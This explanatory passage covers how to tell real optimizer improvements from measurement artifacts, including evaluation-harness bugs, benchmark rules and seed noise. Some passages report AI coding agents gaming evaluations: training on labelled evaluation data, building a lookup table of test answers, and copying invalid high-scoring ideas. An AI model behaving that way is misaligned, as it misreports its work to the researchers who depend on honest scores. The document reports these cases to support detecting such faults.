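# How to tell a real lead from a measurement artifact in optimizer comparisons

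## What an optimizer comparison measures and how it can mislead

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes. Training is a long series of small corrections to the weights, and the optimizer uses each batch of training data to compute the next correction. A better optimizer reaches the same quality with less computation, so researchers keep proposing new ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 list of well over a hundred methods. Each came with a paper reporting significant benefits, and most of the field has never used any of them. The paper that introduces a method is usually also the main evidence for it, and its authors control the baseline, the established optimizer that the new one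 has to beat.

Some of the advantages in such papers are real leads, meaning that the optimizer causes them and they recur in new runs under stated conditions. Others are measurement artifacts, which look the same in a table of results but come from how the experimenters ran, scored or selected the comparison.

### How an optimizer changes the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that in fact came next. After each batch the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight a little the opposite way. With momentum, it follows a running sum of gradients and not just the latest one:

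$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the step size), and $\beta$, a number below 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Gradients that flip sign from batch to batch cancel out, while those that keep the same sign add up. But every weight shares one learning rate. This is a disadvantage in language models because, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) explains, their gradients differ a great deal between parts of the network.

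AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, scales each weight's step separately. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both averages start at zero and so are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

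$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,(d_t + \lambda\theta_t), \qquad \text{where } d_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

The fraction $d_t$ is each weight's average gradient divided by that gradient's typical size, so weights with large and small gradients move at comparable rates ($\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The term $\lambda\theta_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to limit overfitting. Common implementations of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, added the decay to the gradient, so the division rescaled the decay too. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) separated the decay from the gradient and found that the best amount of decay then depended much less on the learning rate.

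Before each step, Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, replaces a weight matrix's momentum with roughly the nearest orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without stretching them. The step is then about the same size in every direction, whereas plain gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is stronger.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) writes the replacement as $U\Sigma V^\top \mapsto UV^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors that Muon discards. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same step from a limit on how far one update may change a layer's output. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, reserves Muon for the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers and leaves biases and embeddings to a standard method.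 So a "Muon run" normally uses both Muon and AdamW, each with its own settings.

### Settings, seeds and held-out data

The learning rate, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter fixes before training. A learning-rate schedule sets how the step size changes over the run. The step size typically rises during a short warmup and then decays towards zero. The loss often drops quickly during the decay, so the loss midway through a run is a poor predictor of the final loss.

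Two runs with identical hyperparameters still end at slightly different scores, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Run-to-run noise is the spread of scores across repeated runs of the same configuration.

Experimenters score each optimizer on data that wasn't used in training. They use a validation set to choose settings and a separate test set only for the final score. The chosen setting did best partly because it suited the particular examples in the validation set, so its validation score is slightly too high.

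### Loss at a fixed budget, or time to a fixed loss

One kind of comparison trains both optimizers for the same fixed budget of steps or hours, and the one with the lower loss or higher accuracy wins. The other kind, time-to-target, measures how many steps or seconds each optimizer takes to reach a fixed validation score.

Comparisons use time-to-target because "this one trains faster" has no definite meaning until a target is set. Dahl and colleagues plotted two runs of Adam on ResNet-50, an image classifier, which ended at 24.0% and 24.4% validation error. The curves crossed several times, and so did the curves of the best error so far, so either run could be called faster depending on where the comparison stopped. A fixed target settles which run was faster, though the choice of target is somewhat arbitrary.

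Comparing optimizers by steps and by seconds can also give different results. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to compute Muon's update, reports that Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss but that each step takes more computation. Counting steps isolates the quality of the update, while counting seconds measures how long a user has to wait, which also depends on how well the code is written. Dahl and colleagues reject step counts for a general benchmark because an entrant could redefine what one step contains.

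### What the observed gap contains

Suppose that a new optimizer beats the baseline by some margin, in loss or in steps. The observed gap is a sum of six parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = E + H + T + W + S + R$$

- $E$ is the true effect, the average advantage that the update rule itself gives over the workloads of interest when both sides have equally good settings. A workload is one combination of dataset, model, loss and target score.
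- $H$ is harness error, a mistake in the evaluation harness, the code that loads a trained model, runs it on held-out data and computes the score.
- $T$ is unequal tuning, the part that comes from one side having better hyperparameters.
- $W$ is interaction with the workload, the amount by which the advantage on the workload tested departs from the average.
- $S$ is selection, the flattery in reporting the best of several runs, settings or metrics.
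- $R$ is random noise, the luck of the seeds.

The experimenter sees only the total, and its parts can interact, so how to divide it among them is largely a matter of convention. In another experiment, Dahl and colleagues compared AdamW with Nesterov, a variant of SGD with momentum, on a small image classifier, choosing the best learning rate for each. Nesterov won, with a test error of 3.76% against 4.07%. Then they changed the stride (the distance a filter moves at a time) in the network's last block. Nesterov's error jumped to 7.26%, while AdamW's rose only to 4.20%. Adding a learning-rate warmup brought Nesterov back to 3.78%, ahead of AdamW again, so the whole reversal could be counted under $W$ or just as well under $T$. Ranganath describes the same difficulty in language-model papers, which differ in model size, data, batch size, schedule and tuning effort all at once, and adds that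 reported gains may shrink under fairer or larger tests.

Repeating a comparison with new seeds is the most familiar precaution, and it does less than many people expect. If single runs scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each optimizer gets $n$ independent runs, the random part of the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

This shrinks as $n$ grows. $H$, $T$ and $W$ don't change, because every repeat uses the same faulty code, weak baseline settings and workload.

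Suppose a new optimizer has no real advantage, but a bug in the harness lowers its loss by 0.010 in every run, and $\sigma$ is 0.002. With one run on each side, the expected gap is 3.5 times the random scatter. With eight runs on each side it is ten times the scatter, and with 32 it is twenty times. Adding seeds therefore makes the wrong result look more certain, and anyone who repeats the experiment with the same code will reproduce the error. In a time-to-target comparison, if the loss near the end of training falls by 0.001 every 15 steps, the bug makes the new optimizer appear to reach the target 150 steps sooner.

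Fresh seeds can remove some of the bias from selection. If the experimenter picks the best configuration, reruns it with new seeds and discards the original score, the new score doesn't include the original seed's luck. It can still favor the new optimizer if the experimenter picked the dataset or metric on which that optimizer happened to look best.

### AlgoPerf v1

Competitive benchmarks try to control some of these terms through rules. One such benchmark is AlgoPerf, from a working group of the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, v1. An entrant supplies five functions, which update the weights, set up the optimizer's internal state, choose the data for each batch, set the batch size and prepare the model for evaluation. The benchmark supplies everything else, including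 the models and the scoring code. Entrants may set only the batch size separately for each workload.

The nine workloads are predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images (with two models), recognising speech (also with two), predicting properties of molecules, translating, and modelling language. All timing uses the same hardware, four A100 graphics processors. The score on a workload is the wall-clock time taken to reach a validation target, within a budget that ranges from about 46 minutes for the MRI task to almost 18 hours for one of the image models.

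The targets are demanding. The ResNet-50 target, a validation error of 22.569%, dates from the 2023 version. Dahl and colleagues set it by trying 200 settings for each of four optimizers, retraining the best configuration 20 times and taking the median result, so half of those 20 runs missed the target. Even a narrow miss counts as an infinite time, so a little random noise can decide whether an entry close to the target gets any credit for that workload.

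Two rulesets govern tuning. Under external tuning, the entrant submits one search space of hyperparameters, or a list of settings, for all workloads. The organisers run several of these settings on each workload and count the best one. In the 2023 rules, they drew 20 settings, repeated the procedure five times and took the median. Under self-tuning, the entrant submits a single configuration for all nine workloads. It gets one and a half times the runtime budget, and any adjustment the algorithm makes counts toward its runtime. Both rulesets limit $T$ because they treat tuning as part of the entry.

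To turn nine times into one score, AlgoPerf uses performance profiles. For each workload, divide an optimizer's time by the fastest entrant's time. The profile $\rho(\tau)$ is the share of workloads on which this ratio is at most $\tau$. Here is an invented contest between optimizers A and B on four workloads:

| Workload | A (minutes) | B (minutes) | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
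| 1 | 100 | 150 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 240 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | misses target | 300 | infinite | 1 |

Each is fastest on two workloads, so both profiles start at 0.5. A's rises to 0.75 at $\tau = 2$ and stays there. B's reaches 0.75 at $\tau = 1.5$ and 1 at $\tau = 2$. The benchmark score is the area under the profile, scaled so that an entrant who is fastest everywhere gets 1:

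$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\tau_{\max}-1}\int_1^{\tau_{\max}} \rho(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With $\tau_{\max} = 4$, the limit in the 2023 design, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.88, because B never fails. These scores also depend on which other optimizers are in the comparison. If a third optimizer is added and finishes workload 1 in 25 minutes, A drops to 0.42 and B to 0.67, although neither has changed. Anyone comparing two optimizers on AlgoPerf should therefore look at the raw times as well.

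### The optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as fast as possible. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a copy of the project's own description, traces the target to Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The main contest ranks entries by training time and allows almost any change. Kasimbeg and colleagues object that an entry can change both the optimizer and the network at once, which leaves the source of a gain unclear.

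The optimizer track (Track 3) removes that freedom. *Leaderboard* (2026), a results log for a group of AI agents working on the track, dates the first baseline entries to 26 April 2026. The rules fix the model, the data and the batch size of 524,288 tokens. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), entrants may change the optimizer, the schedule, the initial weights and hyperparameters such as weight decay. An entry's score is the number of steps it takes to reach 3.28, and the entry must also pass a statistical test so that it cannot win because of a lucky seed.

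Wall-clock time is not scored on this track. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) notes that a method that is slow in seconds but needs fewer steps is valid and even desirable here. A lead is therefore a lead per step, and doesn't show how much time or compute the method needs.

Descriptions of the track give different model sizes. Hu and colleagues report 124 million weights, while *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports 162 million. The difference is about the size of one token embedding table for GPT-2's vocabulary, so the larger figure probably counts the input and output tables separately.

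Everyone on the track trains the same model on the same data, which makes it easy to compare many optimizers with little compute. But the track has only one workload, so its step counts cannot separate $E$ from $W$. It also doesn't limit tuning runs as AlgoPerf does, and Prime Intellect's coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Scores come from about 10.5 million tokens of the validation set, which entrants can check in every trial run.

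## Checking the evaluation code before anything else

An investigator should look first at harness error, the term $H$ in the sum above. Testing the scoring code takes minutes and needs only an existing model, whereas measuring noise or retuning a baseline means training many new ones. A fault in the code also spoils every later check, because they all rely on its scores.

### How good a score can honestly be

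Every test set limits how well a model can score without access to the answers. In classification, the limit comes partly from labelling mistakes. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a model that always predicts the true class scores 97%. A model can score a little higher if it learns the same mistakes from the training labels, for instance because the annotators confused two breeds of dog in both sets. But to reach 99.5%, it would have to repeat at least five-sixths of the annotators' mistakes in the test set, and it is more likely that the test labels got into the training data.

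For a language model the limit comes from the text. Nobody can say for certain how a sentence will continue, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the model's prediction, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q] = \text{entropy}(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The second term, the divergence between prediction and truth, is never negative, and it's the only part that a better optimizer can shrink. The entropy of web text is unknown. A verified score shows only that the entropy is no higher than that score, so a lower score may still be possible. In practice the investigator has to compare the size of the new gain with gains that others have verified.

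OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of spring 2026 produced a score that would be unacceptable in any optimizer comparison. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train a language model that fitted into 16 million bytes. They could change almost anything, not just the optimizer, but the contest's scoring faults can also occur in optimizer comparisons. The score was in bits per byte, which is the model's total coding cost divided by the length of the text. A uniform guess among the 256 possible bytes scores 8. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest, reports a score of 1.2244 for OpenAI's baseline and 1.0565 for the best submission. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, so the 14% improvement took a lot of work.

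On 27 March, one entrant reported a mean score of 0.00000035 bits per byte over three seeds in OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the public list of submissions. *Using Scylla*, the documentation of a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) made for the contest, gives the length of the validation text as 151,080,891 bytes. At the reported score, the model would encode all 50,000 documents in about 53 bits, which is less than seven bytes. Memorising the text in advance would hardly explain this. A file of 16 million bytes holds 0.85 bits for each byte of the validation text, so it could store the text only if someone had compressed it well below the contest's best score. The missing information probably entered during scoring.

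More seeds would not have helped here. According to Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*, an entrant had to beat the previous best by 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) at $p < 0.01$ to set a record. Three runs were usually enough to reach that significance level.

Most faults produce scores that are good but possible, so an investigator should also audit a result simply because it ranks first. Sorting runs by score brings the faulty ones to the top. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, scored by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, either by training on the labelled evaluation file or by computing features from the batch they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score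 fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The starting program scored 0.7148, so over half of the best run's apparent gain disappeared. The spread between the different agents' averages hardly changed, because a few bad runs in a hundred barely move an average.

### Which faults raise a score and which lower it

In a comparison, the harness error is the difference between the errors on the two sides:

$$H = h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

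If one harness scores both optimizers and makes the same mistake with each, much of the error cancels. For example, if it counts 20% too many bytes, both scores and the gap between them fall by a sixth, but the order stays right. None of the error cancels if the experimenter scores only the new optimizer and copies the baseline's number from an older paper, or if the fault affects only one of the methods. Time-to-target comparisons are more sensitive to shared errors, because an error that lowers both losses makes the target easier to reach, and two optimizers can rank differently at an easier target.

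| Fault | Effect on the reported score |
|---|---|
| The training data contain test examples | Too good |
| The scoring code uses the answer, or statistics computed from it | Too good, sometimes nearly perfect |
| The predicted probabilities add up to more than 1 | Usually too good |
| The byte count is too high | Too good (too bad if the count is too low) |
| The code gives unequal batches or GPUs equal weight | Either way |
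| The code divides one GPU's loss by every GPU's token count | Too good, by a factor of the number of GPUs |
| The code drops examples | Too good if they were hard, too bad if they were easy |
| The code counts examples twice | Too good if they were easy, too bad if they were hard |
| The network is still in training mode, or uses statistics from other weights | Usually too bad |

Aggregation errors arise because large test sets are split across several GPUs. If one GPU scores 900 tokens with an average loss of 3.2 and another scores 100 tokens with an average of 4.2, the correct average is 3.3, but averaging the two averages gives 3.7. If eight GPUs score equal numbers of tokens, dividing one GPU's summed loss by the token count of all eight turns a loss of 3.28 into 0.41. Averaging the averages is the more dangerous error because its result looks normal, while 0.41 is obviously wrong.

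Dropped examples usually come from batching. A test set of 50,000 images in batches of 1,024 fills 48 batches and leaves 848 over, and some data loaders discard an incomplete batch, either by default or because of a setting meant for training. If the file is sorted by class, with 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, the score leaves out almost all of the last 17 classes. If the loader instead fills the last batch with repeated images, the score counts those images twice.

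Training mode matters because some layers work differently in training and in use. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. If the experimenter leaves dropout on during scoring, the model runs with parts of the network missing.

A difference in evaluation protocol can distort a comparison as much as a bug can. A language model that reads the test text in separate blocks has little context for the first tokens of each block. Overlapping windows give it more context for those tokens, which lowers the loss for almost any model. Both methods are valid, but an experimenter who uses overlapping windows for the new optimizer and separate blocks for the baseline will measure an advantage unrelated to either optimizer.

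### A perfect log-loss from mismatched labels

In a case described by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ordinary predictions received a perfect score. AIRA2 is a system of AI agents that run machine-learning experiments, and the case comes from an agent at work on a public prediction contest. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, or whether the person had called a tie. The agent wrote its own validation code, which computed the log-loss

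$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} y_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The agent's code stored the true labels as text, such as "winner_model_a", but passed the classes to the scoring function as the integers 0, 1 and 2. None of the text labels matched an integer, so no $y_{ik}$ was ever 1 and the whole sum was zero. The function, from the widely used library scikit-learn, returned 0.0 without an error message. A comment in the agent's code wrongly described the labels as integers.

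Hambardzumyan and colleagues show the fault with three examples, each with predicted class probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The true class had a predicted probability of 0.3 in every example, so the loss should have been 1.20. The code returned 0.0, as it would have for any other predictions.

A scoring bug does lasting harm in an automated search because the search keeps the solution with the best validation score, and no correctly scored solution can beat one that a bug has given a perfect score. AIRA2 therefore uses a separate program to score every solution on the same fixed data, whose labels the agents never receive, and makes the final choice using another set of data not used in the search. With these changes, the system's average percentile rank against human contestants rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours, while without them it went from 56.8 to 56.3. The changes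 also affected the data splits and the selection rule, so the share of the difference due to scoring bugs is unknown.

Hiding the labels didn't prevent every shortcut. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code of every solution and found problems in five of the 11. In a test of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the dataset's public files and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. The scoring arithmetic was correct, so the researchers found the fault only by reading the code.

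### Faulty scores in Parameter Golf

The most extreme scores in the contest came from full rescoring, which adds an n-gram model to the neural network. An n-gram model counts which tokens have followed each short run of tokens and predicts the next one from those counts. Using one is fair if the counts come only from text that the harness has already scored. In *Record*, aamodbhatt claimed a score of 0.0942 using two passes over the validation text. The first pass stored the network's probabilities and built the counts from the scored text, and the second scored the text again with the complete counts.

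If a run of eleven tokens occurs only once in the text, the counts contain one continuation for it, which is the token the code is about to score. An n-gram model that uses these counts gives that token a probability of 1. Most long runs of tokens are unique, so the model predicts most of the text almost perfectly. The method had a self-exclusion setting, presumably meant to leave a token's own occurrence out of the counts, but it was set to 0. The title of the 0.00000035 entry also mentions full rescoring, so the same fault probably explains that score. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio, whose own score of 0.9642 relied on n-gram caching, reports that the organisers banned it retroactively on the day that entry appeared.

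A smaller leak of the same sort was harder to spot. One entry used recent word patterns to raise the probability of likely tokens, but its code decided when to do so by checking whether the token to be predicted started a new word. *Parameter Golf* explains that a fair predictor cannot know this in advance. A later entrant switched off the two parts that used this check and kept a third, which remained in the contest's best model.

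Other entries, with claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0, used invalid probabilities. They combined the neural network with a classical compression method that predicts one byte at a time. To split a token's probability $p$ over its $n$ bytes, they gave each byte $p^{1/n}$, which keeps the product over the bytes equal to $p$. But for any uncertain token of two or more bytes, $p^{1/n}$ is larger than $p$, so the probabilities of the possible next bytes add up to more than 1.

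A text made of four equally likely words, "ab", "cd", "ef" and "gh", shows how this can produce a false gain. Each word carries 2 bits of information, so no valid predictor can average fewer than 2 bits per word. The network gives each word a probability of 0.25, so the faulty formula assigns 0.5 to each letter. The byte-level method correctly gives the first letter 0.25 and the second letter 1, since "b" always follows "a". Averaging the two gives 0.375 for the first letter and 0.75 for the second. Their product is 0.281, which corresponds to 1.83 bits. This is below the entropy, even though each predictor alone already achieves the optimal 2 bits. The mixture can score this low only because its probabilities for the four words add up to 1.125 instead of 1.

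#### Counting too many bytes

A language model predicts tokens, so to report bits per byte the harness has to convert:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

If the code overcounts the bytes, the score improves while the predictions stay the same. Counting them is tricky because the same token can stand for different numbers of bytes in different places. In the contest's standard code, as Mintlify explains, the token for "hello" counts as six bytes, including the space before it, but only five if the previous token marks a boundary such as the start of a document.

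The claimed score for an entry using a custom tokenizer called Scylla was 0.9485. In *Non-record*, andrewbaggio1 reran the entry's training code with a corrected table of token lengths and newly tokenized validation text, and got 1.1289. The bottom row of the following comparison comes from solving the formula for the number of bytes.

| | Disputed entry | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.928 | 1.916 |
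| Validation tokens | 62,363,648 | 62,609,408 |
| Bits per byte | 0.9491 | 1.1289 |
| Implied bytes | about 183 million | about 153 million |

The text has 151 million bytes, so the byte count behind the disputed score was roughly 30 million too high. Anyone who knew the size of the original text could have found the error without training a model. The corrected run even had a slightly lower loss per token, so the model's predictions explain none of the gap.

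The exact cause is less clear. andrewbaggio1 blames 27 tokens that each stand for one byte but were counted as three, and attributes 93% of the gap to byte counting, but the breakdown in the same audit assigns it 0.133 of 0.180, or 74%. In *Using Scylla*, the tokenizer's developers accepted the criticism and named two faults. The table gave each token a fixed length regardless of context, and the tokenized validation text no longer matched the original byte for byte. The corrected run changed both the table and the tokenized text, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

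#### Training on the validation text

The day before the contest closed, an entrant reported a valid record of 1.0576, and others soon followed with 1.047 and 1.043. *Parameter Golf* traces these scores to a data-preparation script that many entrants had copied. The validation set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but by default the script started the training data at document 10,000, so four-fifths of the validation documents were also in the training data. The entrant who submitted the 1.043 had been the first to find and fix the mistake, eight days earlier, but it was accidentally reintroduced the same day.

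Plausibility limits would not catch a case like this, because the false gains were only 1.0% and 1.4%, which an optimizer paper might plausibly report. The gains were presumably small because a tiny model can memorise little of its data in ten minutes of training. Agreement among several entries was no check either, since most of their authors had inherited the same script. OpenAI noticed a similar pattern among the coding agents that most entrants used, which sometimes copied another agent's invalid idea when it scored unusually well.

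### Schedule-Free AdamW and the wrong statistics

Harness errors can also hide a real lead. Kasimbeg and colleagues found an example in AlgoPerf involving Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that averages the weights over time instead of reducing the learning rate towards the end. An experimenter who uses it doesn't have to fix the length of training in advance. It maintains three versions of the weights. The optimizer applies its updates to $z$. A running average of $z$, called $x$, is the model that the benchmark scores. The network computes its gradients at a point between them:

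$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,x_t + \beta z_t$$

The trouble came from batch normalization, a type of layer common in image models such as ResNet-50. It shifts and rescales each internal signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training, it does this using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. For scoring, it uses running averages of both, collected during training, so that the network's answer for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch. This works well with ordinary AdamW because the experimenter trains and scores the same weights.

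In the original AlgoPerf entry, the layers collected their running averages at $y$, but the benchmark scored $x$. Suppose a signal has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 at $y$, but a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at $x$. Normalizing the signal at $x$ with the statistics from $y$ gives a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. ResNet-50 has dozens of such layers, and the distortion can build up across them. The score therefore didn't reliably measure the quality of the weights at $x$, which may have been good.

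In the corrected entry, the training pass at $y$ uses only the current batch's statistics and leaves the running averages alone. Every third step, the network makes an extra forward pass at $x$, without computing gradients, to update the running averages. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, this adds around 11% to the total, and AlgoPerf counts the extra time against the entry. The benchmark's organisers also had to extend their interface to give entrants more control over when these statistics change.

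With the correction, the ResNet-50 run made steady progress instead of stalling, although the entry still missed the target. The corrected PyTorch version came first of 13 entries on the self-tuning leaderboard and reached the target on six of the nine workloads. The uncorrected version came third. But the corrected version also applied weight decay at $y$ instead of $z$ and weighted the average differently, so the rise in rank doesn't measure the effect of the statistics alone.

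The same problem can affect any optimizer evaluated with averaged weights in a network that uses batch normalization. Transformer language models normally avoid it because their normalization layers compute fresh statistics for each token. If an averaging method does well on language but badly on ResNet-50, an investigator should check the batch normalization statistics before concluding that the method suits only language.

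### Tests for the harness

The simplest test replaces the model with one that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its loss must be $\ln V$, which is 10.82 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A result of 15.62 means that the code reports the loss in bits instead of nats. With three classes, the loss must be $\ln 3$, or 1.10. This test would have immediately exposed the mismatched labels in AIRA2. A freshly initialized language model usually predicts almost uniformly, so the first loss in a training log often provides a rough version of the test without an extra run.

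If the reported score is in bits per byte, the test should go through the conversion as well. Parameter Golf's standard tokenizer had 1,024 tokens, so a uniform guess costs 10 bits per token. It cuts the validation text into 62,021,846 tokens, and the correct result is therefore

$$10 \times \frac{62{,}021{,}846}{151{,}080{,}891} \approx 4.11 \text{ bits per byte}$$

A lower figure would point to an overcount of bytes. The expected value has to come from the size of the original text, because a count taken from the harness's own table would contain the same mistake.

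A uniform predictor has the same loss on every token, so it can't be used to detect whether the code drops tokens, repeats them, or averages batches of different sizes without weighting them. To catch these errors, the investigator can bypass the model and feed in made-up losses of 1 for the first token, 2 for the second, and so on up to $N$. The evaluation code should return an average of $(N+1)/2$ whether it runs on one GPU or eight. Reporting the number of scored tokens as well makes the check stricter, because dropping two tokens, such as the first and last, can leave the average unchanged.

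To check whether test labels are leaking to a classification model, the investigator can shuffle the training labels, so that they no longer match the inputs, and train again. With ten equally common classes, test accuracy should fall to about 10%, and on 10,000 test images chance alone typically moves it by only about 0.3 percentage points. An accuracy of 15% would mean that information about the test labels is getting in by some other route, such as an input feature that contains the label. This check doesn't detect examples that appear in both the training and test data, because shuffling scrambles their training labels too.

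The investigator can score a language model on tokens drawn uniformly at random, since it has no separate labels to shuffle. Earlier tokens then don't help predict the next one, so no valid predictor can have an average loss below $\ln V$, apart from a small sampling error. Full rescoring would fall far below this limit because its counts contain the answers. Invalid probabilities can also push the score below the limit, as in the four-word example. The test doesn't require retraining or an estimate of the entropy of real text.

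To find overlap between training and test data, the investigator computes a short fingerprint of every document or image in the test set and searches for it in the training data. Exact fingerprints would have found the 40,000 shared documents in Parameter Golf, provided that the comparison used the original text. They miss near-copies, such as the same article with a different footer. To find those, the investigator has to compare shorter passages.

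The next step is to score a known checkpoint, a saved model whose score someone else has published. The new harness should reproduce that score almost exactly, because without training there is no run-to-run noise and only rounding should differ. A mismatch can mean that the harness uses the wrong tokenizer, test split, image size or byte count, or that it left the network in training mode. But a checkpoint trained with AdamW would have passed this test in AlgoPerf, because only Schedule-Free AdamW was scored at different weights from those at which it collected its statistics. The investigator therefore needs to test a checkpoint from each kind of optimizer in the comparison.

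The most thorough test is to write a second evaluator independently and check that it gives the same result as the first on every example. Comparing only the averages is a much weaker test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The two programs should share as little code as possible. If both had called the same scikit-learn function with the same mismatched labels, both would have returned 0.0.

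The repair of the Scylla tokenizer shows why it helps to check individual examples. Its developers converted 200 validation documents to tokens and back, and 187 came out exactly right. Most of the 13 failures involved characters outside the basic English set, including the Turkish dotted capital İ. These pointed to a fault in how the tokenizer handled capital letters, so the developers rebuilt it to work directly on bytes. In the final check, they counted the bytes in the original text, in the decoded tokens and in the table of token lengths. All three counts were 151,080,891, with no mismatch in any of the 50,000 documents.

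## Measuring run-to-run noise and choosing the number of seeds

Once the evaluation code has passed its tests, the investigator can turn to the random noise term $R$ and estimate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the final score across runs that differ only in their random choices. The value of $\sigma$ determines how large a lead luck alone could produce, and how many runs are needed to detect a smaller one.

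### Where the noise comes from

Most of the randomness in a training run is deliberate, and the seed determines it. It includes the initial weights, the order of the data and, in some networks, dropout. Image models also often train on randomly flipped or shifted copies of the pictures (data augmentation).

Hardware and software can make runs differ even when the seed is fixed. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digit, and a GPU may add numbers in whatever order its parallel threads finish. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian et al., 2020) describes two more causes. Software libraries time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can vary between runs. Parallel data loading can also change the order of the batches.

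Training can amplify such tiny differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, describes a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial weights altered the final predictions as much as a new seed did. Jordan repeated the experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. This sensitivity may explain why studies disagree about which sources of randomness matter most. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order matters more than initialization, while two other groups found the opposite.

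In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) separated the sources more fully for image generators. They scored their models by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Across 25 runs with every source random, FID averaged 34.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44. They then let one source vary at a time. The standard deviation was 0.34 from the random noise that this type of model adds during training, 0.29 from initialization and 0.22 from data order. If these contributions were independent, their squares would add up to give a total standard deviation of 0.50 rather than 0.44, so they must overlap. GPU nondeterminism alone gave only 0.05, even though the final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size.

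Running the same seed twice checks for GPU nondeterminism. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, did this with a 163-million-parameter language model on two rented machines, more than a month apart, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. But a reproducible measurement can still be noisy. If both optimizers use seed 42, the experimenter has only one random draw for each, and repeating the comparison will give the same two draws.

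### Seed studies from 2020 to 2023

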